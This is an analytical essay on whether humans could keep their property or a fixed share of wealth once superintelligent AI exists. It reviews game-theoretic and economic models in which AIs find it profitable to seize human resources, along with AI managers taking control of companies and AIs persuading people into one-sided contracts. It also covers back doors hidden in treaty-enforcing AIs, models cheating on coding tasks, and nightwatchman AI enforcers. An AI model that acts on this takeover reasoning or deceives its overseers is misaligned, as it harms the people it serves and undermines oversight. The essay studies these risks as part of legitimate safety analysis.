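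A-type AIs have the most to fear, and so a motive to defend human property, but they are also the weakest. C-type AIs have the most power to take that property, and they fear losing their own next only if they expect more capable AIs to follow. If progress levelled off, the most capable AIs could adopt Filan's rule without risk. Humans would then be safe only if the AIs that expected to become obsolete were together strong enough to deter the ones that didn't.

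### Rival conventions

Assadi acknowledges that his argument fails if AIs can easily switch to a convention that suits them better. He considers three such conventions: property rights for a single superintelligence, property rights only for AIs that are superhumanly good at coordinating, and property rights for all AIs but no humans.

A single dominant AI would not need a convention of respecting property, because there would be nobody else to draw conclusions from a theft. Assadi thinks this outcome requires a very fast takeoff, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. He uses a model by the researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, because each improvement speeds up the next, and slows if r is below 1.

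Assadi puts the probability that r has been above 1 in recent AI research at perhaps 50%. But past researchers also had growing supplies of chips and data, which would not keep up with a software explosion, so he puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%. He also expects AI skills to stay uneven, as with models that could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. AIs would then spend years working alongside people under human law before surpassing them at everything. However, the skill gaps he lists were observed at one point in time, and his argument depends on some of them lasting long enough for AIs to build up property they would strongly want to keep.

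AIs that coordinated perfectly could also do without property rights, since they could agree on how to use everything. Assadi doubts that AIs could coordinate this well. Even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have reasons to hide their strength or cannot bind their future selves. AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party could hide a back door in the enforcing AI.

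He also argues that a large gap in ability need not lead to theft. A man selling ice cream on a beach is far less organized than Amazon, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. But both are subject to a government stronger than Amazon, so the example is little evidence of what Amazon would do if it were the strongest power in the world.

The last rival to existing property rights is a property system for AIs alone. Assadi points out that most ways to divide a population never lead to war, and that future alliances could mix humans and AIs. He thinks the division between humans and AIs would become dangerous if humans denied AIs rights. Slaves who revolted have sometimes killed free people indiscriminately, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French.

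Critics reply that AIs might respect each other's property through agreements too complex for humans to join. AIs could benefit from keeping the peace among themselves, as countries do, without including anyone who had no power to disturb it. This seems the most serious of the three rivals, because an AI's fear of being next depends on whom the rule excludes. AIs might worry about a rule against the weak or the idle, since they could become weak or idle, but they wouldn't have that reason to worry about a rule against biological humans, since no AI could ever become one.

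### What conquerors took

Those who doubt that property rights would survive point to the Aztecs, who were rich but lost their gold to the better-armed Spanish. Assadi replies that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Even the conquistadors left the peoples they conquered with some property, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, until 1948.

In Mexico and India, however, the conquerors needed the people they had conquered to farm the land and work the mines. The British also governed much of India through its princes because they had few officials of their own. The princes kept their estates while they had something valuable to offer, so they are poor evidence that owners with nothing to offer would keep their property.

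The Cherokee had treaties with the United States government. Under Thomas Jefferson's policy, the government encouraged them to switch from hunting to modern farming, expecting that they would then need much less land and could give up most of it without harm. Assadi says this worked well for the Cherokee until Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties, took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. He blames racism and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He thinks breaking the treaties also hurt Americans, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers, and the wars that followed were costly.

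That is a real drawback, but his theory predicts a different one, that white Americans would have worried about their own farms. They seem not to have, presumably because everyone could see which group was losing its land. The case also shows that a government's promise offers little protection if the government cannot restrain its own people. A society of AIs might sincerely intend to honour human property and still fail to stop some of its members from taking it.

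Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of in which colonists gained by taking everything. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years before the British arrived in the nineteenth century, and its people had lost much of their technology. Assadi says they had no central authority that could negotiate with the colonists. The colonists killed many of them in a short war and removed the survivors to a penal settlement, where their numbers dwindled, though they have descendants today.

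Assadi concludes from these cases that humans would be in most danger if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI developed gradually inside organizations that also included people. That is a reasonable reading, but the cases don't test his central claim, because none of these peoples lived on investments inside the conqueror's legal system.

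### Keeping the peace through trade

A second argument for AI property rights relies on trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, people have a reason to stop it, and each side gains by acting first.

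Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each player can attack, meaning try to permanently disempower the other, or leave the other alone. They assume that war destroys resources and that attacking is better than being attacked.

| What the players do | Payoffs under present law | Payoffs with AI contract and property rights |
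|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, after enough trade |

Under present law, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if both stayed peaceful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Any other payoffs ranked in the same order would lead to the same result.

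Salib and Goldstein propose small contracts between humans and AIs rather than a peace treaty, because if one side broke a treaty there might be no court left to hear the case. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Courts can enforce a deal of that size. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from each deal, so after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue for damages protects it from people who would rather destroy it than pay.

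The calculation counts a gain in the distant future as fully as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that relaxing this assumption would generally just mean that peace needed more deals, but it could mean that no number of deals was enough. If there is a 0.06% chance after each deal that trade will end for good, the expected gain from all future deals is 3 ÷ 0.0006, or exactly 5,000. Any higher chance makes attacking more profitable. At one deal a day, 0.06% is about 20% a year. The payoffs are only illustrative, so the threshold is too, but an AI that expected human work to lose its value soon could easily estimate a chance above it.

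A known end date would be even worse. On the last day, neither side would have future trade to protect, so both would attack. Each would foresee this and try to attack a day earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier day. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no predetermined end.

Even in the best case, peace is one of two stable outcomes. The other is mutual attack, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. AI rights would help by signalling that humans intended to trade.

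Salib and Goldstein's argument, unlike Assadi's, depends on humans having something to sell. They accept that if human labour became worthless, AI rights would no longer protect anyone, and an AI's best strategy would be to seize human resources. People could still sell land and minerals, but only once.

Some writers think human work could stay valuable for a long time, depending on what AIs are short of. An AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because human workers don't use up chips. If it was short of energy, it would do better to take the power supply and let people starve. On Shulman's figures for the energy that human bodies and digital minds use, humans would do badly competing for energy.

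Salib and Goldstein also argue that AIs would find it hard to believe a simple promise not to delete them. Humans would gain nothing by keeping the promise, so AIs would expect them to break it when it became inconvenient. A guaranteed share for humans who produce nothing has the same weakness, because AIs would gain nothing by honoring it.

Without trade, humans would have to rely on the damage they could do. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives them more. If the AIs instead had a 99.9% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 0.1% of resources, they could expect 99.8% from fighting, so humans could hold out for at most 0.2%. That would still be larger than most proposed shares, but it would fall towards zero as the AIs grew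 stronger.

### Trade, tax or theft

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks what happens when humans can no longer fight back. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and needs zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI must either buy it or steal it. Thompson works through four situations, each worse for humans than the one before.

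| Situation | A patient AI | An impatient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing theft costs humans less than putting up with it | Buys the zinc | Buys the zinc |
| People can flee to rival superintelligences | Takes part of the zinc | Takes it all, and people flee |
| One AI rules everywhere | Takes part of it, as a tax | Takes it all |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance | Ignores people |

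In the two middle rows, the AI compares a large gain now with a steady income. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, T what it gets each year by taking only part, and s what it gets in each later year after people have fled or stopped producing much. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. It takes only part if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, this holds when δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

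In the last row, people protect themselves by producing only what they need to live. This leaves almost nothing to steal, so an AI that wants more zinc has to pay people before they will produce it.

Thompson concludes that complete theft requires three conditions at once: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. In the intermediate cases, an AI that holds back still does not respect property, because it takes what it likes and leaves people only enough to keep them working. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, in which a patient owner would feed, educate and heal its slaves because they would produce more.

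The protection also disappears once human work is worthless. Suppose people own land worth 10 to the AI but produce nothing. T and s are both zero because there is no future output to tax or lose, so the AI holds back only if 10δ ≥ 10. No value of δ below 1 satisfies this condition, so even a very patient AI takes the land, and people can't deter it by threatening to stop work.

Thompson only briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from humans, in his conclusion. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might do great harm as a side effect of its own projects. People might then pay it to do less harm, though it is hard to see what they could pay it with. His condition for theft also applies to land that people are merely standing on, if the AI wants the space.

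Assadi's is therefore the only one of these arguments that could apply to people who had stopped working, and it depends on many AIs continuing to fear for their own property.

### AIs trained to obey the law

Some people expect that shares in today's AI companies will one day buy moons or whole galaxies. Critics find this absurd. A property right is an entry in a government's records, and it matters only because the government can enforce it. A superintelligence that wanted the universe for itself would have no reason to honor those records. Even one that cared about people would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

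One reply to the critics is that property could survive because developers had trained AIs to respect it. AI companies already train their models to follow written specifications. A future specification might require an AI to serve its users, obey national law, and defer to a company board in certain matters, which is roughly what a company would ask of a good remote employee. If superintelligence arrived soon after AIs of that kind, people might not have time to replace these instructions with more ambitious ones. The people with the power to change them would mostly be wealthy, and would have little interest in abolishing wealth. This outcome is only a possibility, and it depends on alignment succeeding.

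People disagree about whether current training could produce such an AI. Models have cheated on programming tasks despite specifications that were supposed to prevent it. Sceptics take this as a sign that models have not really adopted their instructions, and that a document written for chatbots will not govern a far more capable AI. Others reply that developers accidentally rewarded cheating during training, so the models may have learned a narrow exception to rules they otherwise follow.

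The company itself might also be the problem. A chief executive who wanted an AI loyal only to him would have difficulty getting one, because he would have to replace the safety staff with compliant, highly skilled people and then retrain the company's main models without anyone alerting the government. But a whole company acting against outsiders would have fewer people to deceive.

Even an AI that obeyed the law perfectly would protect owners only as well as the law did. If a legislature voted to confiscate someone's galaxy, a law-abiding AI would help confiscate it. Individual fortunes would still depend on politics, as they do now. This matters less for humanity as a whole, because the galaxy would pass from one group of humans to another.

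### Giving property away legally

An AI that never broke the law could end up owning everything if people agreed to hand it over. A superintelligence would understand any contract far better than the person signing it, and would probably be extremely persuasive. It could offer a comfortable income for life in return for land or shares whose future value the owner could not judge.

Fear of being next would not lead other AIs to prevent this. They would see a valid contract, and since they rely on contracts too, they would want the courts to uphold it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would increase the risk, because it would let AIs make deals with anyone willing.

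Courts can already cancel contracts obtained through fraud or improper pressure. But a judge has to understand a deal to see what is wrong with it, and a human judge might need one AI to explain a deal made by another. A law against selling certain holdings would be simpler to apply, though it would also prevent some sales that benefit the owners. Even people who kept everything they had could end up with a smaller share of total wealth if AI wealth grew faster.

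## Would human wealth stay a constant share of a growing economy?

An owner's share of total wealth falls when other holdings grow faster. This dilution is the main long-run weakness of a guarantee that consists of ordinary wealth.

Let h be the yearly growth rate of human wealth and g the growth rate of all wealth. If humans start with a share s(0) and both rates stay constant, their share after t years is:

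s(t) = s(0) · exp((h − g)t)

Suppose total wealth grows at 5% a year, and human owners earn that average return but spend 1% of their wealth each year. Then h − g is −0.01, and their share halves every 69 years or so (ln 2 ÷ 0.01). They would hardly feel poor, because their own wealth grows 16-fold in that time, but total wealth grows 32-fold. After ten halvings, or about 690 years, they would be a trillion times richer and hold a thousandth of their original share.

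The human share shrinks more slowly at first if humans own nearly everything, because total wealth then grows at almost the same rate as human wealth. If humans own 99% and AIs that spend nothing own 1%, with equal returns, the AIs take about 460 years to own as much as humans. The human share only then starts to halve roughly every 69 years.

The example also assumes that people spend more as they get richer. If they instead spent a fixed amount each year, equal to 4% of their starting wealth, their spending would matter little when growth is fast. With a 20% return, they would never lose more than a fifth of their share (4 ÷ 20), whereas with a 3% return they would run out of money in 46 years.

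Faster growth makes poor investment returns matter much more. If human wealth grows at 90% of the average rate, the gap is half a percentage point in an economy growing at 5%, but ten points in one growing at 100%. The table shows what happens once total wealth has grown 2.2 billion-fold, about the ratio of the Sun's total output to the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

| Human growth rate, compared with the average | Growth in human wealth | Part of the original share left |
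|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.8 billion-fold | 81% |
| 90% | 260 million-fold | 12% |
| 50% | 47,000-fold | 0.002% |

### Why human returns could lag

Much of what people own would gain little value from automation. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Cheap houses aren't useful for making chips, robots or energy. Company shares should gain more, but 42% of Americans own none.

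The best investments may also be closed to most people. Small firms that grow very fast account for a significant part of economic growth, and while they are private, the gains go to founders, early employees and a few large investors. Private firms now hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell and Patel expect this share to keep rising because more of a firm's value now lies in secret technology, which outsiders find hard to price. They acknowledge that AI could reverse the trend by making such firms easier to value.

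Fees and taxes also lower h. A 1% annual fee has the same effect on an owner as spending 1% a year, but it reduces humanity's share only if the money goes to an AI. The same is true of taxes. A government that taxes rich owners and pays the money to other people changes who holds the human share without making it smaller.

An index fund, which buys a small piece of every large listed company, may not keep up with the growth of the whole economy. It leaves out companies that have not yet listed or do not yet exist, and these may produce most of the growth in an economic revolution. Landowners had this problem in the Industrial Revolution. They began with most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed huge investments, but they still lost their dominance over the next one or two centuries, in many countries peacefully.

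The new wealth took the form of factories, mines and railways. Many industrialists started with a small loan, bought one factory, and used its profits to buy the next, so they did not have to give outside investors a growing stake. Harvests were fairly predictable, so a landlord could charge a farmer nearly everything the land produced beyond what the farmer needed to live on. The landlord had much less idea what a factory would earn on the same land, so he could not set the rent high enough to take the manufacturer's gains.

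AIs that started with nothing could build up wealth in the same way, from wages or from stakes in firms they founded. If the original owners lost 1% of their remaining share to newcomers in each round of investment, their share would halve after 69 rounds. If they lost half of it in each round, they would have less than a thousandth of their original share after ten.

Most descendants of Europe's eighteenth-century nobles do not live on rents from land. The heirs of British noble families are still very rich on average, which some people take as evidence that a landed class can stay rich as the economy grows. But British peers were a small minority of Europe's nobles. England and Scotland had only a few hundred peers between them in 1707, while Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles later in the century. I think the comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because many of these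 families had their land expropriated through revolution or land reform, and it is hard to tell how much they would have lost through dilution alone.

### The case that owners keep their share

Others expect AI to freeze the distribution of wealth. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the argument, then gives several reasons to doubt it. The argument is that once AI can do all work, including founding companies, nobody can get rich through talent. Everyone also has access to roughly equally good AI advice, so everyone earns about the same return on their wealth and each person's share stays about the same.

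Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far outperformed it. An investor who could run a thousand copies of the best AI engineer would not have this difficulty. New companies would then threaten existing wealth less, because whoever had the most money could found the most companies.

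Trammell and Patel go further and argue that owners of capital would receive a growing share of income. In the past, adding machines made each one less valuable, because there were not enough workers to operate them all. The shortage of workers raised wages, and capital has generally received between 20% and 40% of national income. Robots that could replace workers entirely would stay useful however many there were, and their owners' share of income would approach 100%. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that every canonical economic model of automation has this result if automation goes far enough.

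Trammell and Patel expect wealth to go to the owners who start out richest, save the most, and can commit to keep saving. How owners invest also matters. An investor who follows the Kelly rule takes the amount of risk that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, given enough time.

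The two sides mainly differ over whether AIs are owners or property. Trammell and Patel describe future entrepreneurs as "pieces of capital, owned and passed down", so whatever an AI founder earns belongs to a human investor. *Dos Capital*, a reply to their essay, identifies this as an unstated assumption and argues that if AIs could own capital, they would end up with all of it. Trammell and Patel's analysis supports this conclusion, because an AI could save nearly everything it earned and might commit to a plan much more easily than a person could.

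This conflicts with the proposals by Assadi and by Salib and Goldstein, who want AIs to own property so that they have something to lose from a revolt. AIs that save more have a stronger reason to protect property rights, but their saving also reduces the share left to human owners. Making human property safer might therefore require humans to accept a shrinking share.

Keeping AIs as property would not fully solve the problem. Shareholders already find it hard to control the managers of their companies, who know more about the business and care more about each decision. AI managers would know far more than their human investors and act much faster, so they could gain control of companies long before they gained ownership.

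Whether humans keep their share then depends largely on alignment. If people's AIs were loyal and as capable as any others, human owners would have no disadvantage in information or skill. Similarly, an aristocracy that held half the capital in 1800 would probably have kept its share if half of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching it, as long as it didn't spend too much. Without loyal AIs, I find the case for dilution more convincing, because human owners would depend on managers and advisers who had their own reasons to keep the gains.

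### How people could grow poorer as output rises

Dilution alone would not leave anyone hungry, but competition for scarce resources could. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) model an economy whose output is F(K, H + M), where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Because H and M are added together, a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a human one. In the short run, each extra machine worker lowers wages, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose.

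The long-run outcome depends on whether production needs anything in fixed supply. If industry can keep building both machine workers and the capital they use, human wages may return to their old level, even though human labour's share of income falls towards zero. But if production also needs land or another fixed resource, that resource eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the owners of the resource collect all the gains.

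Korinek and Stiglitz add that land's share of income rises over time if the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is below one. In that case, producers cannot easily replace land with machines, so rents rise faster than output as machines multiply. People can lose out even if production doesn't need land and their wages hold steady, because they still need somewhere to live.

Suppose a household spends 30 of its income of 100 on housing, food and energy, and the other 70 on manufactured goods. Its income then doubles and manufactured goods become 90% cheaper, but AI demand makes land and energy so expensive that housing, food and energy cost ten times as much. Everything the household used to buy now costs 307, and it has only 200. It could buy nearly 30 times as many manufactured goods as before if it bought nothing else, but it can't afford the housing, food and energy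 it used to buy.

Korinek and Stiglitz expect this squeeze to build slowly. At first AIs would mostly compete for materials such as silicon, which people hardly need, and humanity as a whole would benefit from cheap AI work. As AIs multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy. People might not starve, but more of them might decide they could not afford children, and the population would shrink.

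It is unclear how soon this would happen. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of global income goes to the owners of natural resources today, with few signs of a rise. They expect the share to stay low for a long time, then approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. If growth is fast enough, this could still happen within a few years. On Shulman's figures, an economy that doubled every few months would reach the Earth's limits for energy use in about three years. Moving industry into space would relieve the pressure, but only if it happened quickly enough.

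High land prices hurt people who have to buy land, but not those who own the land they live on. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest a human "reservation", in which the law would stop people from selling AIs the scarce resources they already own. People could then keep using these resources whatever the market price. Without such a law, many would sell, because AIs could put the resources to more profitable use and might be more patient than humans.

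Energy needs a different rule, because people use it up. Korinek and Stiglitz propose giving humans either permanent rights to a flow of energy or an income that rises with the price of the resources they need. They acknowledge that all of this assumes superintelligent AIs would respect the rights.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Governments would have to protect a reservation from AI buyers, and they might not want to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without being forced. This dependence has encouraged governments to educate their people and extend political rights. Even autocratic governments need some popular support.

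A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, and perhaps had AI soldiers and officials, would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Even if elections continued, AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence voters and politicians and win laws that made them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if no AI planned to seize power, as businesses and governments that relied on people lost out to those that didn't.

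Such a government could reduce the human share without confiscating anything. It could raise taxes on land that AIs would use more productively, or stop protecting small shareholders from AI managers. Either change would widen the gap between h and g.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy but have less and less influence on what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks rich, because land and energy cost too much or because the supply chains for goods made for humans have disappeared. The first can lead to the second, since people with little economic or political influence would find it hard to defend a reserved share of resources.

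One reason for optimism is that working people already support many who do not work. In the United States, roughly a fifth of a well-paid worker's income goes to old people, most of them strangers. Workers accept this because leaving the country or breaking the law would be worse for them, and AIs might accept a moderate tax for the same reason. But retirees can vote, and most workers expect to retire. AIs could also lobby to abolish the tax without breaking any law. Few groups in history, if any, have kept their political power after losing all their economic importance.

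Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of human labour. They argue that the ability to destroy things also gives people power, and that AI might put dangerous weapons within many people's reach. They also expect redistribution to become easier, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work. A commenter on their essay replied that biological weapons would threaten people far more than they would threaten a state that ran on machines. A state that feared such weapons might also want to have fewer people or to control them more tightly. I think the commenter is right that the power to destroy would be a poor foundation for human rights.

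Norway's government has a large income from oil and still treats its people well. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work, so it is only weak evidence of how a state would treat people it had no use for.

The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes two accounts of gradual disempowerment, observes that all such scenarios take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. If progress stopped while governments still needed human workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

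### What a constant fraction would require

To prevent dilution, a rule would have to make human wealth grow as fast as total wealth, whatever people spent or earned. One method is a regular transfer to humans from other owners. If humans hold a share s of total wealth, total wealth grows at a rate g, and human wealth would otherwise grow at a rate h, the transfer has to equal (g − h)s/(1 − s) of other owners' wealth each year. That is about 0.01% for a human share of 1% and a gap of one percentage point between the growth rates, and about 0.56% for a share of 10% and a gap of five points.

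These are small amounts, but calculating them requires measuring all the wealth in the economy, including AI systems, secret technology and factories around other stars. Much of this wealth may never have had a market price. AI owners would have a reason to understate what they had, and human auditors would be unlikely to catch them.

A simpler rule, which would avoid valuing anything, would require every new company to give a human fund 1% of its shares when it started and 1% of any shares it issued later. The fund could spend its dividends but never sell its shares. It would then own 1% of every company indefinitely, including companies that AIs founded with their own savings. AIs could get around this by holding their wealth outside companies, or by taking a company's profits as salaries and fees before it paid any dividends. The rule would therefore have to cover every form in which an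 AI could hold wealth.

A constant fraction of wealth might still not be enough to live on. In the extreme case where the Earth's land was the only wealth, 1% of it would be about 190 square metres for each person now alive, which is enough for a house but not a farm. The income that Korinek and Stiglitz suggest, which rises with the price of scarce resources, would protect people's living standards but let their share of total wealth fall. Protecting both living standards and the share would require setting aside resources for necessities and giving people a fixed fraction of everything else.

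Either version of the rule would also have to apply everywhere at once. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who has equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax on capital. If the investor then puts all new money into the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. The country with the lower tax could soon outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful for anyone to punish. AIs could also build in international waters or in space, where no government has the authority to collect a human share.

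## Could AI systems enforce the share themselves?

No human government would be stronger than a superintelligence, so a guaranteed share would need an AI enforcer at least as powerful as any AI that might try to take it.

Distance also makes it impractical to enforce the share from Earth. The nearest star is a little over four light-years away. If AIs there seized resources that belonged to humans, the news would take more than four years to reach Earth, and a response would take at least as long to arrive. An industry that doubled every year would have grown about 360-fold by then. For the Andromeda galaxy, the news and the response would take about five million years in total.

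Forethought, in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), adds that whoever controls the galaxies near the victim might prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than intervene. It cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the sailing time from England to Australia. News from the nearest star would take about 17 times as long. An enforcer would therefore have to be close to whatever it protected and stop violations before they happened.

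### One dominant AI

The simplest design is a single AI, more powerful than everything else, that has protecting the boundary of the human share as one of its goals. Its developers would have to define the boundary, train the AI to respect it, and confirm that the training had worked while they could still correct mistakes. The AI would then have to build the same goal into every successor and stop anyone from creating a rival.

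Whether an AI would protect the human share depends largely on whether it weighs the boundary against its other goals. An AI that valued the share as highly as a thousand galaxies would accept a year's delay to keep the Earth habitable, since Toby Ord estimates that this would lose only about three galaxies. But it would take the share to gain two thousand. An AI that treated the boundary as absolute would not cross it for any gain, but it would have a strong reason to look for actions the boundary did not forbid, such as shading the Earth without touching it.

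This design doesn't need anyone else's agreement, but nobody could correct it if it failed. A boundary is easier to write down as a goal than human welfare is, but that doesn't help much with Soares's worry that a goal might not last as an AI becomes far more capable. Rival governments would also have good reason to sabotage a project that was about to give one company or country permanent control.

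### An AI built to enforce a treaty

Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes that rival powers agree on the enforcer, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), before anyone builds it. He imagines the United States and China racing towards superintelligence when the alignment problem is largely solved but war is a serious danger. A treaty would replace the race with one AI built to keep the peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea popularized by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which the government does little more than protect people from violence and theft.

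The plan has several steps:

1. The major powers negotiate a written specification of the AI's duties.
2. They inspect its training closely enough to confirm that it follows this specification and that nobody has hidden a back door in it.
3. They give it the resources to prevent invasions and large-scale attacks, while states continue to deal with ordinary crime.
4. The AI blocks or audits any training run that could produce a rival, and improves itself so that other AIs can safely become more capable too.
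5. The powers can change its duties or retire it, but only by consensus.

Neyman expects the AI to rely mostly on warnings. If a country prepared an invasion, the AI would announce that the attack could not succeed. If the country went ahead anyway, the AI would destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. China might insist on an exception for Taiwan, but Neyman thinks a compromise on the specification is realistic because the American states compromised on their Constitution despite serious disputes.

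Verification looks harder. Assadi warned that one party to a treaty among AIs could hide a back door in the enforcing AI, and governments would have the same opportunity. Neyman hopes for a process that the powers would trust "mostly but not entirely". If they couldn't trust a single system, each side could build one to oversee the other side's territory, but someone would still have to settle disputes between the two. He also suggests having one AI decide what to do, another check that the decision is within the rules, and a third act on it.

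This design could protect a human share only if people negotiated it while they still controlled the strongest AIs. Once AIs were negotiating with each other, humans would have little to bargain with. Even human governments could not easily sign a treaty that left the ownership of space to be decided later. A commenter on Neyman's essay pointed out that countries now negotiate knowing that war is the last resort. If an AI made war impossible, something else would have to determine what happened when talks failed. On Earth that could be existing property rights, but most of space has no owner, so governments might have to agree on much of its division before they signed.

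Neyman wants the AI to block early claims to space. He compares such claims to an imaginary treaty in 1700 in which England gave the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for all of the Milky Way outside Earth. Those powers could not have spoken for later generations, and they would not have understood how much they were giving up. A guarantee that fixed humanity's share at one per cent soon after the first superintelligence would face the same two objections. A temporary guarantee would avoid them but give people less security.

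*Treaty-Following AI* makes another proposal, in which states would build the restriction into ordinary AI agents, which would carry out their instructions except where these would breach a treaty. This could make promises between states more credible, but a state that refused to join could still build agents without the restriction, and somebody would have to stop those agents.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

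A nightwatchman AI is an AI placed in every settlement to prevent violations of a few basic rules. Forethought takes the idea from a space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a nightwatchman, an AI system that would enforce rules wherever the probe settled. When the probe reached a star and began to build, the nightwatchman would make sure it remained the strongest power there. It would monitor industrial growth and check every new superintelligence, allowing only those that shared its goals or could not interfere with it. No probe could leave the new settlement without a copy of the nightwatchman, so the same rules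 would apply in later settlements.

The rules would forbid violating property rights, destroying the universe and creating astronomical amounts of suffering. Nightwatchmen would also stop settlers from burning up stars in a race to claim territory. Otherwise, settlers could govern themselves as they wished. They could also ask nightwatchmen to enforce contracts with people around other stars, since neither side could otherwise check whether the other had kept its promises.

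The property rule would protect whatever people already owned, but it would not give them anything new or prevent dilution. A fixed fraction would need a further rule requiring each nightwatchman to set aside, say, one per cent of its star system for humans. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen might collect taxes for public goods, and they could probably collect a human share the same way. That would remove the main practical difficulty with a fixed fraction.

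Forethought asks for "100% reliability". A footnote in *A nightwatchman on every probe* defines this as an expected number of failures far below one across all civilizations and the whole future. About 4 × 10²⁰ stars are within reach. If each star had a nightwatchman, keeping the expected number of failures to 0.01 would require a lifetime failure probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻²³ per nightwatchman.

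The standard is this strict because one rogue settlement might be able to destroy everything, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, puts the chance that anyone could ever do this deliberately at about 25%. Protecting a human share is easier. If one nightwatchman in a million failed and the damage did not spread, people with holdings around many stars would lose about a millionth of their holdings, though people who all lived on one planet could lose everything in a single failure.

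### Safeguards and what Forethought concedes

Forethought acknowledges that its plan would be a lock-in event, which later generations might be unable to reverse. It would therefore delay the first probes until people had thought carefully about the rules and understood the physics well enough to know what nightwatchmen had to prevent. Slow probes, or probes that could not copy themselves, might safely leave earlier. But sending fast probes before nightwatchmen would be reckless, because the settlers might outrun or overpower them.

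A comment on *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests experimenting inside the solar system before anyone leaves it. Each person's resources would increase tenfold in each step, followed by a pause to see what had gone wrong. This would reveal failures while help was still close, though it could not test how the rules worked across light-years.

If all nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug could affect every settlement. Using different designs would avoid this, but each new design is another chance for a serious flaw. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of being flawed. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every settlement is at risk. With twenty, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 18%, but each flawed design affects only a twentieth of the settlements. Twenty designs would better protect a widely scattered human share, but a single design would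 be better for preventing vacuum decay, because one failure to prevent it would destroy everyone.

Nightwatchmen would need extensive surveillance. They might have to monitor every large industrial facility and check what computers were being used for. Forethought accepts that some people would value a future with this much monitoring less. It would limit monitoring to the most serious harms, with less effort spent on detecting tax evasion than on preventing vacuum decay. It says it would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that nightwatchmen would enforce only these narrow rules.

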